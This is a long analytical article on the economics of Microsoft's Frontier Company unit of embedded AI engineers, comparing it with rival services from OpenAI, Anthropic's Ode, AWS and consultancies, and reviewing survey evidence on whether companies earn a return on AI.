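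Microsoft said in October that the number of Copilot customers using credits had grown by more than 75% in a quarter, and that credit use for GitHub's agent features had more than doubled since the billing change. Microsoft didn't give dollar amounts, so these increases may have started from a small base.

### What Hood said about the unit's purpose

The best evidence for Shelton's argument comes from Microsoft's chief financial officer. On the October 28 earnings call, Brad Reback, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, noted that usage-based billing had greatly increased GitHub's revenue. He asked whether the same would happen with Microsoft 365, or whether it would take a lot of sales effort "to get those meters spinning."

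Nadella replied that customers would need to understand both ways of paying. Hood added that this was "also why we've made the investment into the frontier company", along with changes to how Microsoft sells its products. She wanted customers to make full use of their Copilot licences and "understand when the consumption meter is delivering value to them." She expected usage-based billing to spread more slowly outside coding but found the early signs encouraging.

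When an analyst asked how Microsoft would increase its metered revenue, Hood named Frontier Company alongside the sales teams. Critics can take this as close to an admission that the unit is a way to sell metered services. In announcing the unit, Althoff had said a lot about customers' business results and protecting their know-how, but nothing about teaching them when to pay by usage.

Hood's words can also be read more charitably. A customer who doesn't understand the two options might pay usage charges for work that its licences already cover, and someone who explains the difference could save that customer money. Nadella had just said that he didn't want customers to "overbuy one thing". Independent resellers told Millward that they give customers similar advice.

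Hood's answer shows that increasing metered usage is one of the unit's purposes, but not that it is the main one or that the engineers encourage usage customers don't need. Microsoft's targets for its staff would be better evidence. Shelton's account becomes much more convincing if bonuses depend on how much cloud computing a customer uses, and Althoff's does if they depend on a measure like the insurer's cost per claim. A customer can ask how bonuses are set before it signs a contract.

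### How much extra revenue would repay $2.5 billion

Microsoft would need about $3.8 billion of extra cloud revenue to recover its $2.5 billion investment. This assumes the extra revenue earns the 65% gross margin that its cloud business had in the June quarter, which would leave 65 cents of each dollar to pay for the unit. The $3.8 billion is only 1.8% of the $214 billion that Microsoft's cloud brought in during fiscal 2026, and about a twelfth of the revenue it added that year.

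This is a total, not an amount that Microsoft needs every year. Spread evenly, it would be $3.8 million each for 1,000 customers, or about $23 million each for the 164 customers that Microsoft says it served while testing the approach. Only very large companies could plausibly add $23 million to their spending.

The calculation assumes that the extra usage earns the average cloud margin, which is probably too generous. eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* notes that Microsoft doesn't publish a separate margin for Azure. But Hood has repeatedly attributed declines in the overall cloud margin to Azure's growing share of sales. This implies that Azure earns less than the average, and AI usage may earn even less.

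| Gross margin on the extra usage | Extra revenue needed | Share of fiscal 2026 cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | $3.8 billion | 1.8% |
| 50% | $5.0 billion | 2.3% |
| 40% | $6.3 billion | 2.9% |
| 30% | $8.3 billion | 3.9% |

The calculation also assumes that customers pay nothing for the engineers. If they paid $1 billion in fees, Microsoft would need $2.3 billion of extra cloud revenue at the 65% margin. But the calculation understates the revenue needed by treating a dollar earned in five years as worth a dollar today. Without any fees, Microsoft would need about $5.1 billion in total if the revenue arrived in equal amounts at the end of each of the next five years and it wanted a 10% annual return.

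Only revenue that the engineers caused should count. If their customers spend an additional $3.8 billion on Microsoft's cloud but would have added half of that without help, Microsoft would have recovered only half of its investment. Outsiders would find it hard to check how much of the spending the engineers caused, because the companies that get engineers were likely already planning to use a lot of AI.

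The unit may cost more than $2.5 billion. If it charged no fees, Microsoft would need $2.3 billion of extra cloud revenue for each year the unit operates to cover the $1.5 billion a year assumed earlier for staff. If each year's projects kept generating usage for four years, they would need to add only about $580 million a year to customers' bills.

Even on the less favorable assumptions, these sums look achievable for a business that adds tens of billions of dollars in revenue a year. Shelton's account therefore makes financial sense, and Microsoft could afford to do much of the work for free. But whether it recovers the money depends on how many customers use more AI after the first project.

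### Palantir's precedent

Palantir explained the economics of forward-deployed engineering when it listed its shares in 2020. Its prospectus divided customers into three phases: Acquire, Expand and Scale. In the Acquire phase, Palantir ran pilots at little or no charge and lost money on them. In the Expand phase, customers paid more, but Palantir still lost money on them. Customers entered the Scale phase once they brought in more than Palantir spent on them.

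In its prospectus, Palantir measured this by contribution margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of serving and selling to customers, excluding employees' stock awards. In 2019, the margin was about minus 43% for customers in the Expand phase and about 55% for those in the Scale phase. Palantir counted customers as being in the Scale phase only if they were already profitable by this measure, so the 55% figure doesn't show how likely a new customer was to become profitable.

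Palantir's gross margin rose from 67% in 2019 to 80% in 2024. Over the same period, its revenue nearly quadrupled to $2.9 billion, and an operating loss of $576 million became an operating profit of $310 million. This is good evidence that a company can start with expensive work at customers' sites and end up with a profitable software business. But Palantir, founded in 2003, didn't report a full year of profit until 2023.

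Microsoft has some advantages over the young Palantir, as it already has customers, a cloud platform and enough profit to wait for a return. But Palantir mainly sold its own software, which costs little to supply to another user, whereas Microsoft has to provide more computing whenever a customer's usage grows. It may therefore need more revenue than a software company would to recover the same spending on engineers.

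The cost of each project also depends on how much of the work Microsoft can reuse. Wayne Roye, who runs the Microsoft reseller Troinet, told Millward he saw more value in building systems that solve a recurring problem than in customizing agents for individual organizations. Frontier Company promises to build on what makes each customer distinctive. That work may be more valuable to the customer, but it is harder to reuse elsewhere.

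Palantir's early pilots also limited how much it could lose on a customer that never expanded. Microsoft would give up that protection if it took "No pilots" literally and paid for the work.

### The shortage of computing capacity

The break-even calculation leaves out a problem with Shelton's argument. In July 2026, Microsoft couldn't supply all the computing that Azure customers wanted. Hood called the gap between supply and demand "relatively extreme" and said that any capacity Microsoft freed up sold quickly. The shortage continued in October.

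When capacity is short, a new customer's usage can displace someone else's. If the insurer's agent uses computing that another company would have bought at the same price, Microsoft earns nothing extra and still has to pay the engineers. During a shortage, the unit pays for itself only if its customers spend more for the same computing, stay longer, or buy other products.

Frontier Company's customers may well buy other Microsoft products. Nadella gave investors the example of an agent system that manages a supply chain. It uses a company's documents in Microsoft 365, runs on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, and stores its data in an Azure database. Microsoft also sells the tools that monitor and secure it. A large AI company that mainly wants processors to train or run its own models would probably buy fewer of these services. Frontier Company could therefore increase what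 Microsoft earns from its limited computing capacity, though Microsoft hasn't published figures that would show whether it does.

Nadella also prefers a broad customer base. He told investors in October that a cloud provider could get a few quarters of growth from "four customers who buy a lot of capacity", but he didn't consider that a business. He was still willing to sell to large buyers if the price was right. Otherwise, he said, Microsoft would be patient, because building demand among ordinary companies takes a decade.

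He has a point about the risk. Commercial bookings, which measure new and renewed customer commitments, fell 12% in the September quarter, mainly because a few Azure customers had made very large commitments a year earlier. An analyst on the same call put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue that quarter at 11%. Losing one insurer would hardly matter by comparison.

But Microsoft hasn't turned large buyers away. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). That commitment from one customer is almost 12 times the extra revenue in the basic break-even calculation, and Anthropic doesn't need 6,000 people to show it how to use AI. Nadella's preference for breadth is a reasonable long-term strategy, but Microsoft may give up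 easier sales in the short term.

The unit would make the most financial sense if the shortage ended just as its projects grew. Microsoft had hoped to catch up with demand by June 2026, but by April it expected to need until the end of the year, according to Foley. In October, Hood said that some outside suppliers would not deliver their computing capacity until the first half of 2027. If Microsoft has spare capacity after that, it will benefit from having customers whose agents are ready to use it. If the shortage lasts for several more years, Microsoft could probably sell most of the same computing without embedded engineers.

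### What investors want to know

Estrada wrote in July that investors wanted to know whether units like Frontier Company would turn heavy spending on AI into lasting, profitable growth or just delay the payback. Microsoft's shares had fallen about 20% in a year, partly because investors feared that Anthropic, OpenAI and others would take business from its older software. According to Herrera, Copilot's slow start had also worried investors.

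The October results eased some of these concerns. Azure grew by 48%, and Microsoft forecast growth of 49% to 50% for the December quarter. The shares initially rose by more than 4% in after-hours trading. But Hood credited Azure's growth to demand for Foundry and better use of Microsoft's existing processors. Foundry alone had more than 120,000 customers, far more than Frontier Company's staff could have worked with in three months. The results show that demand for AI computing was strong, but they don't establish that embedded engineers created it.

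Frontier Company's budget equals only about 1.5% of the capital expenditure that Microsoft expects in calendar 2026, so it can't delay the payback much by itself. It matters more whether customers keep using their systems after the engineers leave. If they do, Microsoft pays for the engineers once and collects usage fees for years. But if the engineers have to stay, Microsoft must keep paying their salaries to earn that revenue. At the assumed $1.5 billion a year, this expense would lower the cloud margin by about 0.7 percentage points unless customers paid for the work.

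This conflicts with the promise of continuous improvement, because Microsoft profits from fixing the insurer's agent after launch only if the insurer pays for the work or uses enough additional computing to cover its cost.

Microsoft also needs to put its equipment to use quickly, because about three-quarters of its capital expenditure in the September quarter went on equipment with a short useful life, mainly processors. If a processor can earn money for five years, each idle year uses up a fifth of its working life. Hood told investors in July that Microsoft could respond to weaker demand by buying fewer processors, since they take less time to order than a data center takes to build. That would keep Microsoft from buying too many more, but it would still need customers for the ones it already had.

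## The case for other providers: AI labs, Amazon, consultancies and in-house teams

Instead of using Microsoft, a company that needs help with AI could bring in engineers from the lab that makes its AI model, from another cloud provider or from a consultancy, or it could build its own team. These options suit different problems, as the invented insurer shows. In its agent's first month, 700 of the 1,200 mistakes happened because nobody had given the agent the facts it needed about the insurer's business. The other 500 followed no clear pattern.

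### OpenAI and Anthropic

An AI lab's engineers might handle those 500 mistakes best. They may recognize a weakness in the model and know a way around it. If they don't know one, they can report the weakness to the people who train the next version. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, a job advertisement for a post in London, asks for feedback from customers' projects that "changes product and model roadmaps." OpenAI also says its engineers will design systems with its future models in mind, which could save a customer from paying for a workaround that the next model makes unnecessary.

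The Spanish bank BBVA had spent months on a tool for analyzing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer proposed a different design, in which some AI agents check the work of others. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. BBVA is a founding partner in OpenAI's deployment business, so it isn't a neutral source. The design also doesn't seem to require inside knowledge of OpenAI's models, so a good engineer from another firm might have suggested it.

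OpenAI launched that business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, on May 11. OpenAI (2026) says it owns a majority of the venture and controls it, with 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators as partners, led by the investment firm TPG. The venture started with more than $4 billion, some of it for buying other firms. The Next Web reported $10 billion, which may be the venture's valuation rather than the money it raised.

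The Deployment Company's first purchase, the consultancy Tomoro, was to add about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July the company agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) put the combined staff at "hundreds" of forward-deployed engineers. 赵 writes that at the end of July the company was still choosing its first customers and planned to borrow engineers from OpenAI's team.

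Anthropic's venture, Ode, is smaller and aims mainly at mid-sized companies. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) lists community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems as examples of organizations that lack the staff to build AI systems themselves. Anthropic expects the large systems integrators to keep leading this work for the biggest companies. *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each contributed about $300 million of Ode's $1.5 billion, and Goldman Sachs contributed $150 million.

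Ode launched under its present name on July 15 as a standalone company. Hellman & Friedman (2026) describes its core as engineers from Anthropic and the staff of Fractional AI, a services firm the venture bought in May. In August, Ode bought a second firm, Casper Studios. Ode had about 100 engineers before that deal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months*, and roughly 160 by late August, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

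In October, Anthropic also agreed to back a separate European consultancy with the London investment firm Hg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*. The consultancy will have offices in London and Berlin, and the partners expected to start it by the end of the year.

Ode works with several dozen companies. Most pay a fixed fee for a system they then own, and fewer than 10% pay bonuses tied to results, although Ode wants to raise that share. These details come from Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written French news summary. One customer, the software firm LogicGate, paid a few million dollars for an agent that helps set up new clients. LogicGate owns the agent and is selling it to other companies.

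Fixed fees partly address Lane Shelton's objection that Frontier Company's engineers are there to increase metered usage. Anthropic put in only about a fifth of Ode's money, so most of Ode's backers need Ode itself to make a profit, however much its customers use Anthropic's Claude models. But two of those backers, Blackstone and Apollo, have been in talks to help finance AI chips for Anthropic, according to The Next Web. If they do, they would have a reason to want more people using Claude. Shelton's objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's venture, because OpenAI controls it.

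A customer that wants to compare models has less reason to hire a lab's engineers. OpenAI's announcement describes connecting OpenAI's models to customers' systems. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) reports that Ode calls its approach "Claude-first" and uses rival models where Claude doesn't fit. But when Ode bought Fractional AI, Fractional ended an eleven-month partnership with OpenAI. Millward reported that Frontier Company offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as open-source and industry-specific models.

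The value of this choice depends on the task. If several models can do the job, as Nadella says they can for most common office work, a lab engineer's inside knowledge adds little. It should add the most on tasks that even the best models can barely do.

### Amazon, Google and Salesforce

Amazon's best argument is that its engineers will leave once the customer's own engineers can run the systems. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, announced its unit on June 30 with a $1 billion investment. According to Amazon, the customer's engineers first watch the AWS team, then build alongside it and finally take over. The AWS team leaves documentation and a structured record of what the customer's data means, stored in the customer's AWS account. For the insurer, this could include the rule about the two repair firms that list their drying equipment twice.

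Each AWS team has five or six engineers and stays for about 45 days, according to Quartz (2026). Bensinger reported for Reuters that AWS would send five or six teams, a much larger commitment. If Quartz is right, even 2,000 engineers working in teams of six could complete about 2,700 projects a year. If Frontier Company's 6,000 people also worked in teams of six but stayed with each customer for a full year, they could serve about 1,000 customers.

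Forty-five days may be too short for a learning loop. The insurer's engineers had to build the agent first, and they found the two main causes of mistakes only after a month of live claims. Amazon says AI agents now do so much of the building that projects take days instead of months. A team might then finish the system in two weeks and still see its first month of results. But AI does less to speed up a security review or an argument about who may approve a payment, and one such delay could use up the remaining time. The customer's own staff would have to make the first revision, which is a good test of whether the training worked.

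AWS charges a fixed price based on outcomes rather than an hourly rate, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). Besides engineers, AWS's $1 billion investment covers marketing funds, money for partners, and cash and credits for customer projects. If the credits pay for AWS services, they cost Amazon less than their face value, so the $1 billion is at least as hard to compare with other budgets as Microsoft's $2.5 billion.

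Amazon's unit resembles Microsoft's in other ways. It combines outside hires with existing staff, and its head, Francessca Vasquez, told CNBC that AWS had offered such services for years but had never put them in one business unit. The systems run on AWS, so Amazon also earns more when customers use them more. AWS customers can choose among models, and the company's October product roundup lists new ones from Anthropic and Amazon. An AWS spokesperson told reporters that the company expected to work alongside the OpenAI and Anthropic ventures.

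Liang (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* that Google is also competing to hire these engineers. Google develops leading models and runs a large cloud, so it could make both the labs' case and Amazon's. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, also announced a similar practice in 2026, Millward reports. Its natural customers are companies that already keep their sales and service records in its software, since an agent for sales or service would need those records.

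| | Microsoft Frontier Company | AWS unit | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $2.5 billion, period not stated | $1 billion, including credits and partner funds | More than $4 billion, including outside investment | $1.5 billion, mostly from outside investors |
| Staff | 6,000, not all engineers | "Thousands" | Hundreds of engineers | About 160 engineers |
| Models | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source and specialized | Amazon, Anthropic and others | OpenAI | Claude first, rivals where it doesn't fit |
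| Who employs the engineers | Microsoft | Amazon, or a partner on some projects | The venture, with some on loan from OpenAI | Ode, working with engineers from Anthropic |
| Who pays | No published price; Microsoft may subsidize some projects | Customers, at fixed prices based on outcomes, with some Amazon funding | No price in the launch announcement | Customers, mostly through fixed fees |

### Consultancies

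A consultancy's main advantage is that it may have worked with the customer for years. An adviser who has already rebuilt the insurer's claims department might know the repair firms' habits, or at least which handler to ask. AWS acknowledges this in its pitch to partners, saying they "already hold the customer relationships" and know the industry. Anthropic likewise relies on Accenture, Deloitte and PwC to bring Claude to the largest companies.

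Consultancies can also work with several suppliers, and the largest already do. Microsoft and Anthropic both name Accenture and PwC as partners. Accenture also belongs to a partner network in which OpenAI is investing $150 million, according to 赵. An insurer might use Microsoft 365, store its claims on AWS and prefer Claude. Few suppliers would have engineers who knew all three products well, but a large consultancy could assemble a team that did.

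Working with every supplier doesn't make a consultancy independent of them, though. Capgemini, one of the partners Microsoft named when it launched Frontier Company, has invested in OpenAI's Deployment Company, as have McKinsey and Bain & Company. Capgemini may give good advice on whether to use OpenAI's engineers, but it earns something if the client hires them. A client can ask its adviser to disclose any investments in AI suppliers and payments from them.

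The big consultancies now compete with the companies whose products they install. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described Anthropic's venture as a direct rival to the world's largest consulting firms. The Next Web reported that Accenture's shares had their worst day ever in June because investors feared that AI would take over consulting work. But the consultancies also sell tax advice, run outsourced departments and manage large reorganizations, and a few hundred engineers at OpenAI and Ode can't replace much of that. The threat will be more serious if AI lets small teams do work that used to require hundreds of consultants.

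### Microsoft and its partners

EY is both a partner and a possible competitor of Microsoft. The five-year alliance the two companies announced in May 2026 is worth at least $200 million a year if they spread the money evenly, and EY is also a large Copilot customer. But EY has its own forward-deployed engineers, according to CX Network's *Microsoft joins FDE bandwagon with $2.5bn Microsoft Frontier Company*, so it may sometimes compete with Frontier Company for work.

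EY and the other four firms that Microsoft named are big enough to negotiate. Foley thinks the launch is "likely not good news for other partners," because Microsoft could now deal directly with customers that those partners used to serve.

Microsoft promised at the launch to work closely with its partners, and Althoff had told CRN in May that the partner network was "really the only way" Microsoft would succeed with AI. CRN's *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and AWS all present their engineers as a complement to partners, not a replacement.

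If Frontier Company can serve only about 1,000 customers at a time, most of Microsoft's partners will never compete with its engineers, which partly supports Microsoft's position. A reseller that manages Microsoft 365 for dentists and small law firms has little to fear. The partners most at risk are specialist firms that build AI systems for large companies, especially if Microsoft subsidizes its own engineers. A firm with 200 employees can't give away a $600,000 project in the hope of future cloud revenue, because that revenue would go to Microsoft.

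Amazon made its partners a more specific offer. Under the scheme Millward describes, a partner can add its own engineers to an AWS team, or lead the project with AWS engineers on its team. In partner-led projects, the partner keeps the resulting tests, tools and records of design choices, and can reuse them for its next client. This appeals to the partner but should worry the customer, because Nadella advises companies to own these things themselves. An insurer that hires such a partner should settle in the contract who owns the tests built from its claims.

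Some larger resellers have been strengthening their ties with the labs. Tony Olzak, chief technology officer of Trace3, told CRN that his firm was moving quickly through Anthropic's partner program. Apollo, whose funds own Trace3, also backs Ode. Justin Copie, who runs Innovative Solutions, was similarly positive about OpenAI in *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud* (Haranas, 2026). Neither was talking about Frontier Company, and a reseller has little to gain from criticizing a supplier in public. Still, a partner that can also sell Claude or OpenAI's models depends less on Microsoft.

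Smaller firms can also compete on service as well as price. Many people who plan AI projects at large organizations have told CX Network off the record that they prefer smaller providers because they expect more attentive and better tailored support. These are anonymous impressions, not a survey, and having a Microsoft engineer in the customer's office every day might change some minds.

### Whether there are enough engineers

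The number of forward-deployed engineers depends on who counts as one. Microsoft's 6,000 are mostly existing staff and not all engineers, and Amazon's "thousands" also include people it moved from other jobs. Suppliers can quickly create large numbers of forward-deployed engineers by giving existing employees a new title, and some of those employees will be very good at the job, but this doesn't increase the total number of people who can do the work.

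People with the full set of skills are harder to find. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) describes the job as a mix of software engineering, sales and work on the supplier's own product. Companies had already sharply increased their hiring for it in early 2025, more than a year before the big suppliers announced their units. OpenAI's salary range for the role is 60% above the usual pay for solutions engineers, who help customers fit a product into their systems, according to Paraform's *What Is OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026). Paraform is a recruiter and benefits if the job seems scarce and well paid, so the true premium may be smaller.

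A premium of this size would matter even to Microsoft. If new engineers cost 60% more than the $250,000 a year assumed earlier for an average employee, 1,000 of them would cost $400 million a year, or 16% of the unit's $2.5 billion. Microsoft might also have to raise its current engineers' pay or risk losing them to OpenAI.

Ode seems to be shorter of engineers than of money. Its $1.5 billion comes to more than $9 million for each of its 160 or so engineers, compared with about $417,000 per person at Frontier Company. Ode will spend some of this on buying firms, and investors don't expect it to use all the money at once, but it could clearly afford more staff. In October, Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, said Ode couldn't keep up with demand, according to 财联社's *Anthropic进军欧洲咨询业，加速抢食传统IT咨询市场* (2026). In November, the labs and their investors were still working out how to hire enough engineers,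 according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*.

OpenAI and Ode have each bought two firms to get staff, which is fast but mostly moves engineers from one employer to another. When Ode bought Fractional AI, OpenAI lost a partner. So several suppliers probably can't each hire thousands of experienced people at once. They can train software engineers from other departments, or use AI to get more done with the people they have. If Amazon is right that agents can do most of the building, the shortage of programmers will ease before the shortage of people who can get a claims department to change how it works. Althoff says Microsoft already has many people who can do that.

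The shortage may affect the quality of customers' teams. The first few hundred projects are likely to get the most experienced engineers, and later ones may get people who are learning on the job. A customer should ask for the names and records of its engineers, and for a say in any replacements.

### In-house teams

A company that builds its own team has to recruit in the same market, usually with less money and a less famous name. But its employees already know more about the business, and what they learn on one project stays in the company. They also have no reason to favor one supplier's cloud or model. At Banco Popular Dominicano, business teams built risk agents with simple tools.

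Some investment firms that own many companies have begun to place their own AI experts in those businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026). Hg has 150 such experts and plans to keep them after its consultancy with Anthropic opens, 财联社 reports. The consultancy will also serve the companies Hg owns, so Hg evidently sees a use for both. Few other businesses could keep 150 specialists busy, but a group with ten subsidiaries might share a team of five.

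For a single company, the choice depends largely on how many AI systems it wants. Suppose the insurer could buy each system for $600,000, or employ three engineers at a total cost of $750,000 a year. If the engineers built one system a year, it would cost more than buying one. If they built two, each would cost $375,000, a saving of $225,000. But if recruiting the team took six months longer than bringing in outside engineers, the insurer would miss six months of savings from its first system, or $744,000 at the first month's rate. The team would have to build four systems, which would take two years, to make up for the delay.

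The comparison leaves out revisions, which favor the in-house team. Its engineers could update the agent whenever repair prices or policy terms changed, while an outside supplier might charge for each visit. But if one of the three engineers left, the insurer would lose a third of the team's capacity and perhaps the only person who understood how the agent checks policies.

The insurer could avoid most of the delay by hiring outside engineers to build the first system while it recruits its own. The new employees would work with the outside engineers and then take over, much as Amazon proposes. This costs more at first because the insurer pays for both teams for a few months. The supplier also has to train the people who will replace its engineers, so the contract should tie part of the fee to the insurer's staff revising the system without help.

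## Whether companies are failing to earn a return on AI

In arguing for Frontier Company, Microsoft assumes that many companies have bought AI and gained little from it. Estrada made a milder claim in July 2026, writing that measurable results remained inconsistent for many companies. Both claims are hard to check, partly because people use "results" to mean four different things: a company uses AI, its workers save time, they produce more, or the company makes more profit.

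Return on investment concerns only the last of these. It is the gain from a project minus its cost, divided by its cost. A project that costs $100,000 and adds $150,000 to a company's earnings, before subtracting that cost, has a return of 50%. If the project adds nothing, the return is minus 100%, even if many people use the system and like it.

### From a saved minute to a dollar of profit

NHS England cited a saving of 43 minutes a day per worker when it announced its rollout of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Over 220 working days, that would come to about 158 hours, worth about $6,300 at $40 an hour. A seat costs $360 a year at the list price of $30 a month. If all the saved time became useful output, the return would be about 1,650%.

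The seat pays for itself if at least 5.7% of the saved time, or about two and a half minutes a day, becomes useful output, which seems a very low threshold. But the company pays the same salary however the worker spends the saved time, so if none of it goes to useful work, such as an extra sales call, the company loses $360.

Suppose the company has 1,000 such workers. They save almost 158,000 hours a year, about as much as 90 full-time employees work. The company's accounts don't record saved hours, so profit rises only if it sells more or spends less, for instance by not replacing some people who leave or by sending less work to outside firms. If it does neither, the only effect on its accounts will be an extra $360,000 in software costs.

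Even a good return can be hard to see in a company's profit. If 10% of the saved time becomes useful output, each seat produces about $630 of value and the return is 75%. For 1,000 workers, the gain after paying for the seats is about $271,000. That would raise an annual profit of $20 million by 1.4%. Changes in prices and sales could easily hide an increase that small, so the finance chief could accurately report no visible effect.

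Adding five hours of training at $40 an hour and $100 of technical support to the price of the seat would bring the first year's total cost to $660 and raise the share of time that must become useful to about 10.5%. Unused seats raise that share further.

The same problem affects the larger projects that Frontier Company sells. The invented insurer's agent cut the cost of a claim from $24 to $9.10, but that calculation counted each of the 4,125 hours its handlers save a month as worth $40. The insurer gets that money only if it employs fewer handlers, settles more claims with the same staff, or gives them work it would otherwise have paid someone else to do. If they all stay and have nothing else to do, the insurer pays the same wages plus $16,000 a month for computing, and it never recovers the $600,000 it spent on the system.

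### How many companies use AI

Estimates of adoption differ widely, though it should be the easiest of the four to measure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses put the share using AI at 18% in December 2025. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached a quarter. The paper's own survey, conducted with central banks and a university between November 2025 and January 2026, found that 78% of US firms used AI. McKinsey's figure for organizations around the world is nearly 90%.

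Much of the difference comes from whom the surveys reach and what they count. Most US businesses are very small, and small firms use AI less. The Census figure for early 2024 was 5% of businesses, but 9% when businesses were weighted by number of employees. Yotzov and colleagues counted a firm as a user if its executive ticked any item on a list that included image processing, robots and autonomous vehicles.

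None of these figures shows how much a company uses AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and a parallel survey of US employees found about 1.8 hours. This casts some doubt on large claims about time saved, such as 43 minutes a day, or about 3.6 hours a week. To save that much, someone who used AI for 1.8 hours a week would have to do 5.4 hours of work in that time, three times their normal speed. Some people may manage this, and people with a Copilot licence may use AI more than the average employee, but it would be a surprising average for a whole workforce.

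### What executives and employees report

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026. About the same share as a year earlier, 37%, said AI had contributed at least somewhat to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes (a common measure of operating profit). Among those whose organizations used AI, the share scaling it beyond pilots rose from 38% to 44% over the same year. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and described its value as significant.

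At the same time, 80% of the people who used AI in their own jobs said it made them more productive. This would fit the Copilot example if most of the saved time never became extra sales or lower costs. But people may also overestimate how much time they save.

The 37% is a share of respondents, not a count of companies whose accounts McKinsey examined. More than 400 of those who answered the question about their own work were middle managers or employees who managed no one, and many of them probably had little idea how AI had affected their company's profit. The other 63% did not necessarily work for companies that lost money on AI. Even respondents who saw no effect on total profit reported gains in particular departments. About four in ten of those whose organizations used AI to manage supply chains said it had reduced costs there.

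Yotzov and colleagues had a better sample for judging whole companies. They surveyed nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The respondents were unpaid, and in the US survey the Atlanta Fed, part of the US central bank, checked their identities. They estimated how AI had affected their firm's sales per employee over the past three years by choosing among five answers, from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. Of these firms, 89% reported no effect, and the average gain over the three years was 0.29%.

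Some of the 89% did not use AI. Since 69% of the firms used it, at most about one in six of those firms can have reported an effect. Among firms that reported a gain, the average works out to about 2.6%. The economists had to assign a number to each answer, counting any gain below 5% as 2.5%, so these averages are rough. An executive whose firm had gained half a percent might also have answered "no effect", since few people could detect so small a change.

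For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 US finance executives near the end of 2025 how much AI had changed output per worker. The answers averaged about 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones. The economists also asked how much AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, and from those answers they could calculate that revenue per employee had changed by only 0.6%. The executives reported almost no change in operating costs.

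Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects a delay, because companies spend time learning and experimenting before the benefits reach their revenue. This happened with earlier technologies such as computers. They also note that the gains executives reported for 2025 closely match the revenue gains they expected for 2026, which averaged 1.8%. But executives may simply overestimate how much more their staff produce. If there is a delay, revenue per employee should catch up, and repeating the survey could show whether it does.

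The forecasts deserve some scepticism. Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, several times the gain they had seen so far. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce over the coming year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. However, AI models improved a great deal during 2026, mostly after both surveys by economists had ended.

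### Small gains on small spending

Most companies have not spent much on AI, so an effect of 0.6% does not necessarily mean they are failing to earn a return. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median large firm, with at least 500 workers, expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, while the median small firm expected to spend $357. Both amounts are less than the annual list price of one Copilot seat.

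For a company that sells $200,000 worth of goods per employee, a 0.6% gain adds $1,200 per employee. If the company keeps 30% of that after paying for materials and other costs, it earns $360 on spending of $258, a return of about 40%. If it keeps only 15%, it earns $180 and loses money. The calculation is crude because it combines an average gain with a median cost, but it shows that a gain too small for most executives to notice could come from anything between a good investment and a poor one. The surveys are therefore little help in estimating the typical company's return.

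The companies that Frontier Company wants as customers spend far more than this. About 30% of the large firms in the survey expected to spend more than $1 million in 2026. Finding no effect on profit is a more serious problem for a company that has spent $50 million on AI than for one that has bought a few hundred user licenses. Neither the McKinsey results nor the economists' averages report returns separately for the biggest spenders, so they don't show how many companies have spent that heavily without finding an effect.

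### Evidence from accounts and other records

Company accounts would be better evidence than opinions, but they don't show how much of a company's profit came from AI. So researchers can only compare companies that use AI with companies that don't, or compare the same companies before and after they adopt it.

Yotzov and colleagues matched the British firms in their survey to the firms' published accounts. Firms with higher output per worker were more likely to use AI, after allowing for industry and size. This doesn't show that AI made them more productive, because well-run firms may try new technology sooner.

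The economists also cite work that relies less on executives' judgment. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish administrative records to study AI chatbots and found almost no effect on pay or employment at the workplaces that had adopted them by 2024. That result fits the view that AI had changed little, but a company could have earned more profit without changing pay or employment. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found large gains in output among customer-support workers at a software company. Support centers count how many problems each worker resolves, so the study could measure output directly instead of estimating time saved.

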